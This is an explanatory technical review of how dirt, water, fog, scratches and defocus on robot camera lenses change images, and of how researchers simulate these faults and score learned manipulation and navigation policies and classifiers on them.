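# Lens contamination, blur and partial occlusion in robot cameras, and their effect on learned policies

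## Robot cameras, learned policies and what counts as a corrupted image

Lens contamination is dust, grease, water, mud or condensation on a camera's lens or on the lens protector, a flat transparent window that many housings have in front of the lens. It degrades the image, as do scratches, poor focus and anything that covers part of the lens. If a robot chooses its movements from camera images, these faults can change what it does.

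Many of these robots now run a learned policy, a function fitted to data that maps the robot's observations to its next actions. Older control software usually estimated an object's coordinates, then planned a path to it. A learned policy often maps pixels directly to movement, so engineers have no intermediate estimate to check when a smudge has shifted the result.

### An arm, two cameras and a cup

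A robot arm picking up a cup from a table might use two cameras. One stands beside the table and records the whole scene. The other is mounted on the wrist, so it moves with the gripper and gives a close view just before the grasp. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) describes a real six-jointed arm with this setup, in which each camera records 640 × 480 pixel images 20 times a second. Two-armed robots usually have three cameras. The robot in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), for example, has one on its head and one on each wrist.

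The policy works on much smaller images than the cameras record. Software on the cup-grasping robot shrinks each frame to 168 × 224 pixels, so each pixel in the policy's image covers nearly 3 × 3 camera pixels. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the wrist cameras record 1056 × 1280 pixels, and software crops each image and shrinks it to 224 × 224. Shrinking an image may blend a speck of dust into its surroundings, but it also reduces the rim of the cup to a few pixels.

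Besides images, the policy receives readings from the robot's own joints. For the two-armed robot, these are 16 numbers: seven joint measurements per arm and one for each gripper. A dirty lens doesn't affect these readings, so the policy can still use them to locate the gripper, but it needs the cameras to locate the cup.

What comes out is a movement command. In *Visible Touch* (2026) a single action consists of seven numbers: a shift along three axes, a rotation about three axes, and a command to open or close the gripper. Most current policies predict a short sequence of such actions at once, an action chunk. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, write the chunk predicted at step t as

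Aₜ = (aₜ,₀, …, aₜ,H₋₁), drawn from π( · | oₜ, sₜ, g),

where π is the policy, oₜ the images, sₜ the joint readings, g the instruction and H the number of actions in the chunk. The robot executes only the first E of them, with E smaller than H, then takes new images and predicts again.

H and E determine how often camera images can influence the arm. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), the policy predicts 10 actions and the robot executes 8 of them at 15 per second, so the policy uses a new image about every half second. The cup-grasping robot's chunks have 50 actions, or 2.5 seconds of movement. While a chunk runs, the arm moves without using new images. A momentary glitch between two predictions can therefore have no effect, but if it occurs during a prediction, the robot may follow the resulting plan for half a second or longer.

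### How the policy learns, and how researchers score it

Many of the policies in recent tests are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and output robot actions. A VLA is built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that has learned to relate pictures to text. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical VLA into three parts: a visual encoder turns the image into a list of feature vectors, a projector converts those vectors into a form that a language model accepts, and a policy based on the language model computes the action. A corrupted image enters at the encoder, and its effects have to pass through the projector and the policy before they reach the arm.

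The usual method, summarised in *FoveaVLA* (2026), is to add an action-producing component to the pretrained model and train the whole by imitation. The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in expert demonstrations. A person steers the arm to the cup many times while a computer records every observation o and action a. Training then adjusts the policy to minimise the total of L(π(oₜ), aₜ) over all recorded steps, where L measures how far the policy's action is from the person's. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) supplies 50 demonstrations for each simulated task, while Fu and colleagues collected 1,000 for a real pick-and-place task.

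Every observation in that sum comes from the demonstrations. If the demonstrators kept the lens clean and steered competently, they include no examples of what to do with a smeared image, and few of what to do when the gripper is 5 centimetres to the wrong side of the cup.

After training, the arm runs in a closed loop. Each action changes what the camera records next, so errors affect later inputs. If the gripper drifts left, the next wrist image shows the cup further to the right. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the arm has lifted the cup, failed or run out of time. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task. In simulation, a program checks for completion by testing conditions such as whether the bowl is in the drawer.

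Success rates from real robots are much coarser than those from simulators. Fu and colleagues ran 500 simulated episodes for each group of tasks, but only 10 trials per task and condition on their physical robot, where one dropped object changes the success rate by 10 percentage points. A success rate also doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. Lee and colleagues instead report average task progress for their real robot.

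### A robot that has to find its way

Navigation is the other main test setting. In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated robot with one forward-facing camera and images of 224 × 224 pixels. At each step, the robot can move ahead 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or end the episode. In one task, PointNav, it receives the coordinates of its goal along with position and compass readings, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. In the other, ObjectNav, it receives only the name of a kind of object, such as a television, and must stop within a metre of one with the object in view. Episodes are limited to 300 steps.

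These agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outcomes, without expert demonstrations. The reward was 10 points for success, plus credit for each reduction in the distance to the goal, minus 0.01 per step. Unlike a policy cloned from competent demonstrations, such an agent has wandered off course many times during training and had to recover, but the images it trained on were still clean.

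Navigation papers often also report success weighted by path length. A failed episode scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path the robot took. A long detour on the way to the television therefore lowers this score but not the success rate.

### Faults of the lens

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, went through the front camera of a vehicle part by part and listed how each part can fail. Several of the failures they assign to the lens concern any robot that works outside a clean room:

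- dust and dirt, on the outer surface or between the inner lenses
- water drops, which they list under rain
- condensation, which can form when the outside air cools sharply
- a scratched or cracked lens, for example after a stone strikes it
- defocus, from a focusing fault or a broken vibration-reduction mechanism

Anyone can wipe a camera's outermost surface, but dirt further in takes longer to remove and sometimes needs a specialist. Robots in kitchens and workshops also collect greasy smudges. Tape, packaging or a slipped cover can block part of the view. Fu and colleagues reproduced both smudges and blockages by putting oil on a camera lens in one test and a plastic cover over it in another.

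All these faults alter the light before the camera measures it. Ceccarelli and Secci list a separate group that arises later, in the image sensor and its processor: dead pixels, banding, and noise that the processor fails to remove. Corruption means any change to the image that comes from the camera or its signal rather than from the scene, so it covers both groups. Many experiments mix the two, and a policy's average score "under corruption" may depend more on electronic noise than on lens contamination.

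Simulated corruptions also have a severity setting, and the scales differ between papers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use levels from 1 to 5 for most of their visual corruptions. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), a later navigation benchmark, uses a number between 0 and 1. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) sets severity by the number of particles on the simulated lens, from 15 to 150. It tests software that works out a camera's position from its images, a related problem in which lenses also get dirty.

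### Dirt travels with the camera

A cereal box in front of a cup and a blob of grease on the lens can both hide the cup, and in a single still image the two can look much alike to a policy. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens when the camera moves. The box is part of the scene, so a robot can move its wrist camera to one side and look behind it, and there is a body of research on choosing such viewpoints. The grease is a camera-fixed occlusion, which stays at the same place in the image wherever the camera goes, so changing the viewpoint does not remove it.

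The distinction holds strictly for the blocked pixels but less strictly for the cup. When the wrist camera moves, the cup shifts in the image and may come out from behind a small smudge. The scene camera in the example never moves, so a smudge that covers the cup will keep covering it until something moves the cup, and the arm has to rely on its wrist camera until then. A navigation robot with one lens has no second view, but as it turns and drives, different parts of the room pass behind the dirt.

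Dirt on a lens stays in the same place in the image, but that alone does not make it harmful. The robot's gripper fingers also usually fill the same corner of every wrist image, and the policy learned with them in view because they were in the demonstrations.

### Persistent and per-frame corruption

Dirt also stays the same from one frame to the next, which makes it a persistent corruption. The camera or simulator generates a per-frame corruption afresh for each frame. Sensor noise is the standard example, and another is the "black-out" in the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, which replaces each frame with a black one at a fixed probability. If a black-out hides a cup in one image in five, the other four still show it, but a smudge over the cup leaves the same gap in the next image, so any error this causes in one action chunk is likely to recur in the next.

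"Persistent" corruption means different things in different papers. For Jiang and colleagues, who train a navigation robot, it means applying one type of corruption to every frame of an episode. Hefny and colleagues also keep the dirt pattern itself constant, and they generate a crack once per image sequence. Their condition is stricter, because an episode with spatter in every frame can still have drops that appear in new places in each frame, which no real lens would produce. Persistent corruption also does not have to be present from the start. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, each episode begins with clean images, and the corruption appears while the robot is already operating.

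Real faults differ in how fast they change. Scratches do not change, and dust changes slowly. A droplet can run down the glass within seconds, and condensation clears as the lens warms.

### The standard task suites

Most of the evidence comes from a few simulated collections of tasks. Three are for arms:

- LIBERO has 130 everyday manipulation tasks with written instructions. Ten-task groups vary the layout, the objects or the goal, and a further group, LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10, has ten longer tasks.
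- CALVIN, by Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2021), tests whether an arm at a desk can carry out five instructions in a row, drawn from 34 tasks such as opening a drawer; a common score is the average number completed, from 0 to 5.
- Meta-World, which *Meta-World* (2019) introduced, has 50 distinct tasks for a single arm, and *Meta-World+* (2025) scores them by the mean success rate.

The other three are for navigation:

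- Room-to-Room (R2R), from *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), tests whether an agent can follow written directions through scanned real buildings. The directions average 29 words, according to *HOP* (2022).
- Room-Across-Room (RxR), by Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020), sets the same kind of problem in English, Hindi and Telugu, with directions that average 78 words.
- RoboTHOR, from *RoboTHOR* (2020), has 89 simulated apartments, some of which also exist as physical rooms, to test whether agents trained in simulation work on real robots. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built their benchmark on it, and *SpikingNav* (2026) still uses both.

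### Two open questions

These suites were built for other purposes, and researchers added the corruptions later. They took many of them from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers, which are programs that assign one label to each picture. Classifiers have a much longer record of such tests than robots do. However, Chattopadhyay and colleagues argued that a single prediction and a sequence of decisions are such different tasks that a corruption that is hard for one need not be hard for the other. A classifier can label a blurred cup correctly without locating its rim, but a robot arm needs to know where the rim is. The arm may not need the fine texture that a classifier uses to tell dog breeds apart. These differences leave open whether results from classification carry over to control, and for which faults.

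Closed-loop control also raises the question of what determines whether a policy recovers from an error caused by a corrupted image. Suppose a smear makes the policy estimate the cup's position a centimetre too far left. The next wrist image may show the offset clearly enough for the policy to correct it and grasp the cup. But the gripper may instead nudge and turn the cup, creating a situation that no demonstration contained, in which the policy makes a larger mistake. This is compounding error, where early mistakes lead to states in which the policy makes worse ones.

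## How dirt, water, scratches and poor focus change the image

How a smear affects a policy depends first on how it changes the pixels. A dirty layer in front of a lens blocks some of the light headed for the sensor and scatters other light into the wrong pixels. Water drops also bend light, and a badly focused lens spreads it. Some of these effects stay in one part of the frame, while others reach all of it. Shrinking the image for the policy weakens only some of them.

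### Light lost and light added

Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, describe both effects of dirt with one equation. With g for the total light that falls on the lens, each pixel of the recorded image I is

I = I₀ · a + g · b.

Here I₀ is the image a clean lens would have produced. The attenuation map a gives the fraction of light that gets past the dirt at each pixel, from 1 for clean glass to 0 for complete blockage. The map b gives the share of g that the dirt scatters into each pixel. Both maps describe the dirty lens and stay the same from frame to frame, while I₀ and g change with the scene. A lens collects light from a wider field than the sensor records, so a lamp outside the picture can add to g.

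On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the rim of a cup might have a value of 0.6 and the table behind it 0.4. Dirt that lets 80% of the light through and adds 0.15 of stray light changes these values to 0.63 and 0.47. The difference between rim and table falls from 0.20 to 0.16, or from 40% to 29% of their average brightness. The stray light causes all of the relative loss, because dimming alone would reduce both values by the same proportion.

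The edge of a cup stays in the same place in the image when the lens is dirty. The dirt multiplies the clean image by a factor a, so fine detail survives at reduced strength wherever a is above zero. Where a is zero, the pixel contains no information about the scene behind the dirt.

Gu and colleagues tested the equation by projecting shifted checkerboards onto a scene and photographing it through a dirty lens. The black squares emit no light, so any brightness recorded there was scatter. They predicted the fully lit image from the darkest and brightest values at each pixel, with a mean error of 0.6%. That supports their assumption that stray light depends on the total illumination and not on what lies behind the dirt. The assumption failed in outdoor video where some of the dirt covered bright sky and some covered shaded ground. Grease, dust and droplets deflect much of the light only slightly,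 so the stray light partly resembles the nearby scene.

### Dust and the width of the aperture

Each point in the scene sends light across the whole width of the aperture, the opening that admits light to the lens, and the lens focuses that light onto one spot on the sensor. A speck on the glass blocks only part of this bundle of light. *An Optical Model for Image Artifacts Produced by Dust Particles on Lenses* (Willson, Maimone and colleagues, 2005) calculates the fraction lost as the area of the speck divided by the area of the bundle where it crosses the glass. Close to the lens, the bundle is about as wide as the aperture. A speck 0.2 mm across therefore blocks at most (0.2/2)² = 1% of the light from any point in the scene if the aperture is 2 mm wide, and at most 4% if it is 1 mm wide.

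Dust therefore affects small robot cameras more than it affects a photographer's lens. Gu and colleagues smeared house dust and fingerprints on a 50 mm lens that opens to about 28 mm, and the same speck would block less than 0.01% of that opening. They found that scene detail survives behind lens dirt, but this is less certain for a camera with a 1 mm aperture, which a single crumb can cover completely.

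If a speck is clearly smaller than the aperture, its shadow has the shape and size of the aperture, and the speck's size affects only how dark the shadow is. A speck about as wide as the aperture blocks nearly all the light at the centre of its shadow. A much larger speck casts a shadow in its own shape, with soft edges.

Willson and colleagues tested this with particles about 0.25, 0.5 and 1 mm wide on a window in front of a 24 mm lens. With a 1.1 mm aperture, the shadows were 90 to 102 pixels wide, compared with a predicted 98. With a 2.2 mm aperture, they were 191 to 203 pixels wide, compared with a predicted 195. At each aperture, the shadows were about the same size but had three levels of darkness. The actual particle sizes varied too much to check the predicted darkness, so the experiment supports the width formula more firmly than the 1% and 4% figures.

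A shadow of a few per cent can be negligible or serious, depending on the contrast of the scene. The landing software on NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers estimated sideways drift by matching patches of ground between successive images. In a model used to prepare for the mission, simulated specks of 0.1 to 0.25 mm blocked 2.6% to 16% of the light. The contrast of the ground could be as low as 0.5%, so a fixed spot could stand out more than the terrain. After 100 simulated runs, the engineers judged that the software coped well enough with one or two specks and left it unchanged.

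The rovers' driving software was more tolerant. It estimates distance by matching the left and right images from a pair of cameras. In 3,780 simulated cases with up to 2,000 specks, each no larger than 45 micrometres, it lost no more than 3% of its distance estimates. Both rovers later drove with dusty cameras without noticeable loss. However, this software discards any match that fails its consistency checks, whereas a learned policy normally outputs an action for every image it receives.

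### Poor focus

A lens brings only one distance into sharp focus. A point at any other distance spreads into a disc on the sensor with diameter

c = A · f/(S₁ − f) · |S₂ − S₁|/S₂,

where A is the diameter of the aperture, f the focal length, S₁ the distance at which the lens is focused and S₂ the distance of the point. You, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *Adherent Raindrop Modeling, Detection and Removal in Video*, use the same formula in other letters to calculate how blurred a raindrop on a window looks.

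Suppose a wrist camera with focal length f = 4 mm and aperture diameter A = 2 mm is focused at 500 mm as the gripper closes in on a cup 100 mm away. The blur disc is 2 × 4/496 × 400/100 = 0.065 mm wide, or about 65 micrometres. On a sensor with 3-micrometre pixels, that is about 21 pixels, and the full-size picture looks plainly out of focus. But if software shrinks the image from 1,920 to 224 pixels wide for the policy, the disc shrinks to between 2 and 3 pixels. At the scale of the cup, each point on the rim is spread over 1.6 mm.

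Most of this fault therefore disappears before the policy receives the image. A 21-pixel blur applied to the 224-pixel image would be more than eight times as severe, so a blur setting means little without the size of the image it was applied to.

### The gap between window and lens

A speck on the lens protector is also an object far out of focus, and the same formula gives the width of its shadow. For the wrist camera above, S₂ is now the distance from the lens to the protector:

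| Distance to protector | Width of shadow on the sensor | Share of frame width | Width in the 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 1.6 mm | 28% | 62 pixels |
| 20 mm | 0.39 mm | 7% | 15 pixels |
| 50 mm | 0.15 mm | 2.5% | 6 pixels |

A 0.2 mm speck adds roughly a tenth to these widths. The model of Willson and colleagues gives the same numbers. In the limiting case, a speck in the plane of the aperture shadows the whole image evenly. The shadow narrows with distance across the three rows of the table, but its centre hardly gets darker, since the speck blocks 1.0% of the light at 5 mm and 1.2% at 50 mm.

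A 4 mm blob of mud is wide enough to cover the whole aperture. The region it blacks out takes up 28% of the frame's width if the protector is 5 mm away and 3% if it is 50 mm away, so a larger gap makes a single blob less harmful. But a larger gap also brings more of the protector into view. The visible strip of glass is less than 1 cm wide at 5 mm and about 7 cm wide at 50 mm. If mud has spattered the whole protector, a larger gap therefore puts many more blobs in the picture, each smaller and with a steeper edge.

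### Grease and haze

A film of grease covers the whole aperture, so light for every pixel passes through it. Even one fingerprint on the lens affects much of the frame, because light from widely separated parts of the scene crosses the same patch of glass. The film absorbs little light but scatters light from lamps and windows over the image. In the equation, a stays fairly close to 1 while g · b rises nearly everywhere, so dark areas turn grey.

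Clean cameras also lose contrast to scattered light, but less than cameras with greasy lenses. *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007) describes how light scatters repeatedly inside a camera's optics, body and sensor, so that bright objects reduce contrast over the entire field of view. Grease on the front of the lens adds another scattering surface.

Shrinking the image does not reduce the haze from grease on the lens. Each pixel of the 224-pixel image is an average of about 73 camera pixels, so if the grease adds 0.15 to each camera pixel, it also adds 0.15 to the average. A mild haze may therefore reach the policy at full strength even when an obvious focusing error does not.

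### Scratches and glare

In even light, a scratch deflects too little light for anyone to notice. It shows when a lamp or the sun is far brighter than the rest of the scene. Wu, He and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal*, calculate the result from the pupil function P, which describes how each point of the aperture changes the strength and phase of a light wave. The image of a single bright point is then

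PSF = |F{P}|²,

where PSF stands for point spread function and F is the Fourier transform. A clean round aperture produces a compact spot. A fine line across the aperture adds a long streak at right angles to the scratch, running through the image of the lamp. Dust adds a rainbow-like effect, and scattering can also leave a haze around the lamp.

A scratch is permanent, but the streak it causes changes with the light and the camera's position. The streak runs outward from the light source, so it moves across the frame as the arm turns the camera, and it disappears when no strong light reaches the lens. A policy may work all morning behind a scratched lens protector and then have trouble when the sun starts to shine through the window.

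Reflections cause a different kind of glare. According to Wu and colleagues, each surface between air and glass reflects about 4% of the light, or less than 1% if it has an anti-reflective coating. Light that reflects twice travels towards the sensor again and can form a bright disc or arc in the wrong place. Two reflections at 4% return 0.16% of the light, which is still visible if the source is thousands of times brighter than the scene. A lens with five elements has ten surfaces, and so 45 pairs of surfaces that can cause a double reflection. A flat protector adds two surfaces, which raises the number of pairs to 66. *Toward Real Flare Removal* (2023) notes that protective glass often produces a flare placed symmetrically to the light source.

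The protector is also the part most likely to be scratched. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Removing Image Artifacts From Scratched Lens Protectors* that plastic protectors scratch so easily that the resulting faults are generally worse than those from a dirty lens. Their claim concerns cheap webcams and phones, and a robot with a hard glass window may do better.

### Water drops

A drop on a window is a small lens, flat on one side and curved on the other. *Study of Magnification and Angular Resolution of a Single Water Droplet* (Chakhnashvili and Bakhtadze, 2025) gives its focal length as R/(n − 1), where R is the radius of curvature and n the refractive index. Water has n ≈ 1.33, so the focal length is about three times the radius, or 4.5 mm for a drop with R = 1.5 mm. The drop forms a tiny image of a cup half a metre away, but this image is within a few millimetres of the drop,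 much too close for a camera focused on the cup to record it sharply.

If the camera focuses on the drop, it records a miniature of the surroundings. *Waterdrop Stereo* (2016) compares each drop to a fisheye lens, and You and colleagues measured the scene shrinking by a factor of 20 to 30 inside one. A cup 100 pixels wide would be 3 to 5 pixels wide inside the drop. Larger drops also distort the miniature. According to Chakhnashvili and Bakhtadze, a drop's surface stays nearly spherical up to about 2.7 mm across. Above that size, gravity flattens the drop, and even rays near its centre no longer meet at one point.

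On a robot camera focused on its work, the drop is a blurred patch. You and colleagues describe a pixel in or near it as a mixture,

I = (1 − α) · Iₑ + α · Iᵣ,

where Iₑ is light directly from the scene, Iᵣ is light that has come through the drop, and α is the share of the light path that the drop covers. Consider a 3 mm drop on a protector 10 mm in front of the wrist camera. In the 224-pixel image, it replaces the scene completely in a patch about 16 pixels wide, and it mixes with the scene in a zone that extends to about 78 pixels across. Since Iᵣ comes from a large area of the surroundings, the patch is a soft average of the room. It can be just as bright as its neighbourhood, so a program that looks for dark spots may miss it.

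Drops may also stay in place longer than expected. In the rainy scenes that You et al. filmed, the fastest drop moved 0.48 pixels per second. A robot arm could complete a grasp while such a drop hid the same part of the image.

### Condensation and the dew point

Fog forms on glass that is colder than the dew point, the temperature at which the surrounding air becomes saturated with water vapour. The Magnus formula, a standard approximation, gives it as

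T_dew = 243.12 · γ/(17.62 − γ), with γ = ln(RH) + 17.62 · T/(243.12 + T),

where T is the air temperature in °C and RH the relative humidity as a fraction. In a room at 22 °C and 50% humidity, γ is 0.77 and the dew point is about 11 °C. A robot that rolls in from a cold store with its camera at 4 °C will have a fogged lens until the glass warms past 11 °C. If the difference from room temperature halves every ten minutes, that takes about seven minutes, and the water already on the glass still has to evaporate. Over a steaming sink, where humidity may reach 80%, the dew point rises to about 18 °C, and a lens only slightly cooler than the room will fog.

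The droplets that fog a lens are far smaller than the aperture. Covering half of a 2 mm opening would take 800 droplets, each 0.05 mm across. Every pixel receives light through a similar number of droplets, so the loss is nearly even over the frame and the main effects are blur and a bright veil. Ceccarelli and Secci say that condensation on the lens alters the image, while condensation in the camera body can result in no image at all.

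### Real mud, water and fog: the CLP dataset

Optical models describe one drop or speck at a time, but a dirty lens protector can have hundreds of irregular ones. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) photographed real contamination for *CLP*, a dataset presented at the computer vision conference CVPR. They put a phone in a 3D-printed holder with a thin glass plate 0, 1, 3 or 5 cm in front of its camera. They dirtied the plate by splashing it with wet soil, spraying it with water or holding it in steam.

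The dataset has 300 scenes, indoors and outdoors, by day and by night, with the camera pointing up, down or straight ahead. Each scene has nine images: one without any glass, and one through clean glass and one through contaminated glass at each of the four gaps. Four annotators outlined the objects in the image without glass, using 114 categories, and the same outlines apply to the other eight images. The scenes had to stay still across all nine images, so the dataset contains no motion.

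Park and colleagues used 240 scenes for training and 60 for testing. The main task was semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a category such as cup or table. Unlike a classifier, the network has to find where the cup ends. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, this is the area shared by the prediction and the correct outline, as a percentage of the total area covered by either. These percentages are then averaged over categories, so a perfect score is 100.

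The table gives scores for three of the eight networks. Mask2Former and DINOv2 trained on contaminated images from the dataset, and DINOv2 also had a large encoder pretrained on diverse pictures. SoMA trained only on the images without glass.

| Network and condition | 0 cm | 1 cm | 3 cm | 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, clean glass | 41.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| Mask2Former, water | 39.5 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
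| Mask2Former, mud | 27.4 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 17.3 |
| Mask2Former, condensation | 30.3 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 32.5 |
| DINOv2, clean glass | 53.3 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| DINOv2, water | 56.0 | 53.8 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| DINOv2, mud | 40.2 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 24.2 |
| DINOv2, condensation | 40.3 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 39.3 |
| SoMA, clean glass | 57.4 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 57.5 |
| SoMA, water | 55.2 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| SoMA, mud | 36.1 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 22.5 |
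| SoMA, condensation | 32.7 | 36.9 | 37.2 | 35.5 |

In the supplement to *CLP*, clean glass lowers the average score by at most 0.6 points compared with no glass, so the glass itself is not the cause of these losses.

Comparisons between gaps are more reliable than comparisons between contaminants. The scores for the four gaps come from the same scenes with the same kind of dirt, but each scene has only one contaminant, so the scores for mud, water and condensation come from different scenes. This difference in scenes may be why DINOv2 scores higher through wet glass than through clean glass.

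On mud, Mask2Former's score falls 37%, from 27.4 to 17.3, as the gap grows, even though it was trained on muddy images at all four gaps. The other seven networks lose between 33% and 44% of their scores over the same range. But Park and colleagues also say that the position and coverage of the contamination often matter more than the gap. They base this on a different measure, the pixel-by-pixel similarity between contaminated and clean images, which varied more with the pattern of mud or water than with the gap.

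The two findings are compatible if distance acts largely through position and coverage. Example images in the supplement show muddy regions shifting and changing in size as the plate moves away. The geometry of the wrist camera would suggest this, because at 5 cm the picture takes in a strip of plate several times as wide as at 1 cm, and the mud appears as smaller patches with sharper edges. A segmentation network may mistake these edges for the outlines of objects. The experiment does not separate these causes, which would require mud to cover the same share of the view at every distance. The 5 cm scores therefore do not prove that a deep housing is worse for a robot, since a single splash near the edge of a distant window may fall outside the picture.

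With condensation, scores change little as the gap grows, which fits the account of fog as an even veil. Mask2Former and SoMA score lowest at 0 cm, by about 2 to 4 points, a difference that could arise if the fog thinned between photographs.

SoMA did well for a network that had never trained on a dirty image. Park and colleagues conclude that methods trained only on clean images beat those that adapt to unlabelled contaminated ones, such as DAFormer. But much of SoMA's advantage may be unrelated to dirt, because it already leads DAFormer by 12 points through clean glass. The two also use different encoders. SoMA builds on DINOv2, while DAFormer's encoder was pretrained on a standard set of labelled photographs.

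The scores also differ widely by object. Through mud, three of four networks score below 2 on pens, and all four score below 30 on cables, while keyboards score between 54 and 91. The supplement gives no matching scores through clean glass, so part of the difference may exist because thin objects are hard to outline in any image.

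## Imitating lens faults in software and scoring classifiers on them

Photographs of real mud and water are slow to produce and cannot change as a robot moves, so most tests of learned policies use software to add an imitation of the fault to each clean image. Many of the methods come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C contains corrupted versions of photographs from ImageNet, and a classifier has to choose one of 1,000 labels for each.

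ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, including electronic noise, blur, weather and file compression, each at five severities. Only frost represents material on the glass, though defocus is also a lens fault and glass blur imitates the view through a frosted pane. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra types for tuning and left them out of the main score. One of these, spatter, imitates rain or mud on the lens. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier can cope with a dirty lens.

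### Four recipes

The software package YAMLE includes a copy of the ImageNet-C code, adapted to other image sizes. The settings below are those it uses for images wider than 64 pixels.

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average over a disc around it. The disc's radius is 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels at severities 1 to 5, so at severity 5 each point of the scene spreads into a disc 21 pixels wide.

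Glass blur starts with a light Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The nearest pixels count most, and the standard deviation σ sets the width of the blur. The code then swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour, up to 1 pixel away in each direction at severity 1 and up to 4 at severity 5. It makes one to three rounds of swaps, depending on the severity, and then blurs the image again.

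Fog needs a random cloud pattern P, with values from 0 to 1. The code starts from a coarse grid, fills in each midpoint with the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats this on finer grids with smaller offsets. With c for the strength of the fog and m for the brightest value in the image I, the result is

I′ = (I + c · P) · m/(m + c).

If the brightest value in the original image is 1, severity 1 (c = 1.5) reduces each pixel to 40% of its original value and adds up to 0.6 of fog. Severity 5 (c = 3) reduces each pixel to 25% and adds up to 0.75.

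Spatter begins with a random number for each pixel. The code smooths these numbers and keeps only the regions above a threshold, which leaves irregular blobs. At severities 1 to 3 the blobs are water, and they cover about 3%, 14% and 24% of the image. The code shades them according to the distance from their edges and adds a pale turquoise to the image. At severities 4 and 5 the blobs are mud, and dark brown replaces the scene beneath them. The smoothing gets weaker from severity 1 to severity 4, so the blobs become smaller and more numerous. A policy that fails at severity 4 but not at severity 3 may have trouble with mud specifically, not just with more spatter.

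### From error rates to one score

A classifier's error rate is the share of pictures for which its first choice of label is wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure it at each severity s from 1 to 5 and compare the total with that of AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012. For a model f and a corruption type c, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)],

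where E(f, s, c) is the model's error rate at severity s. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors compensates for differences in difficulty. AlexNet mislabels 81.9% of foggy pictures but only 56.5% of artificially brightened ones.

The table works this out for ResNet-50, a later standard network. Its average errors follow from the published ratios.

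| Corruption | AlexNet, average error | ResNet-50, average error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 61.5% | 75% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 73.5% | 89% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54.1% | 66% |

The mean of the three ratios is 76.7%, which happens to equal ResNet-50's mCE over all 15 types.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate on every picture, clean or corrupted. On clean pictures, AlexNet has an error rate of 43.5% and ResNet-50 has one of 23.9%. Glass blur adds about 39 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and about 50 to ResNet-50's, so ResNet-50 still misclassifies about seven in ten of the blurred pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which subtracts the clean error from each term before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105% on it, slightly worse than AlexNet.

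A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the picture gradually changed in size. These sequences resemble a robot's camera stream more closely than single pictures, but the classifier's answer doesn't affect the next frame.

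### What helped classifiers

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that larger networks did better. ResNeXt-101 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 62.2%, compared with 68.2% for the smaller ResNeXt-50, and its relative score also improved. Many later gains came from data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. The benchmark's rules discourage training on the test corruptions, but an augmentation with a different name can still produce a similar picture.

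In a small experiment in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on overlaid copies of an image, some of them shifted sideways. The networks became better at recognising motion-blurred pictures, even though they had never trained on any. Training with colour changes did not produce this improvement. Overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur, so the networks had in effect trained on images similar to those in the test.

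To measure the similarity, they used the last hidden layer of a trained classifier. For any alteration t, f(t) is the average change in that layer's output when t is applied to a set of images. The distance between an augmentation scheme A and a corruption C is then

d(A, C) = min ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖,

where the minimum runs over many sampled augmentations a, and the mean over samples c of the corruption. The minimum suits the problem because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, the error on a type of noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6.

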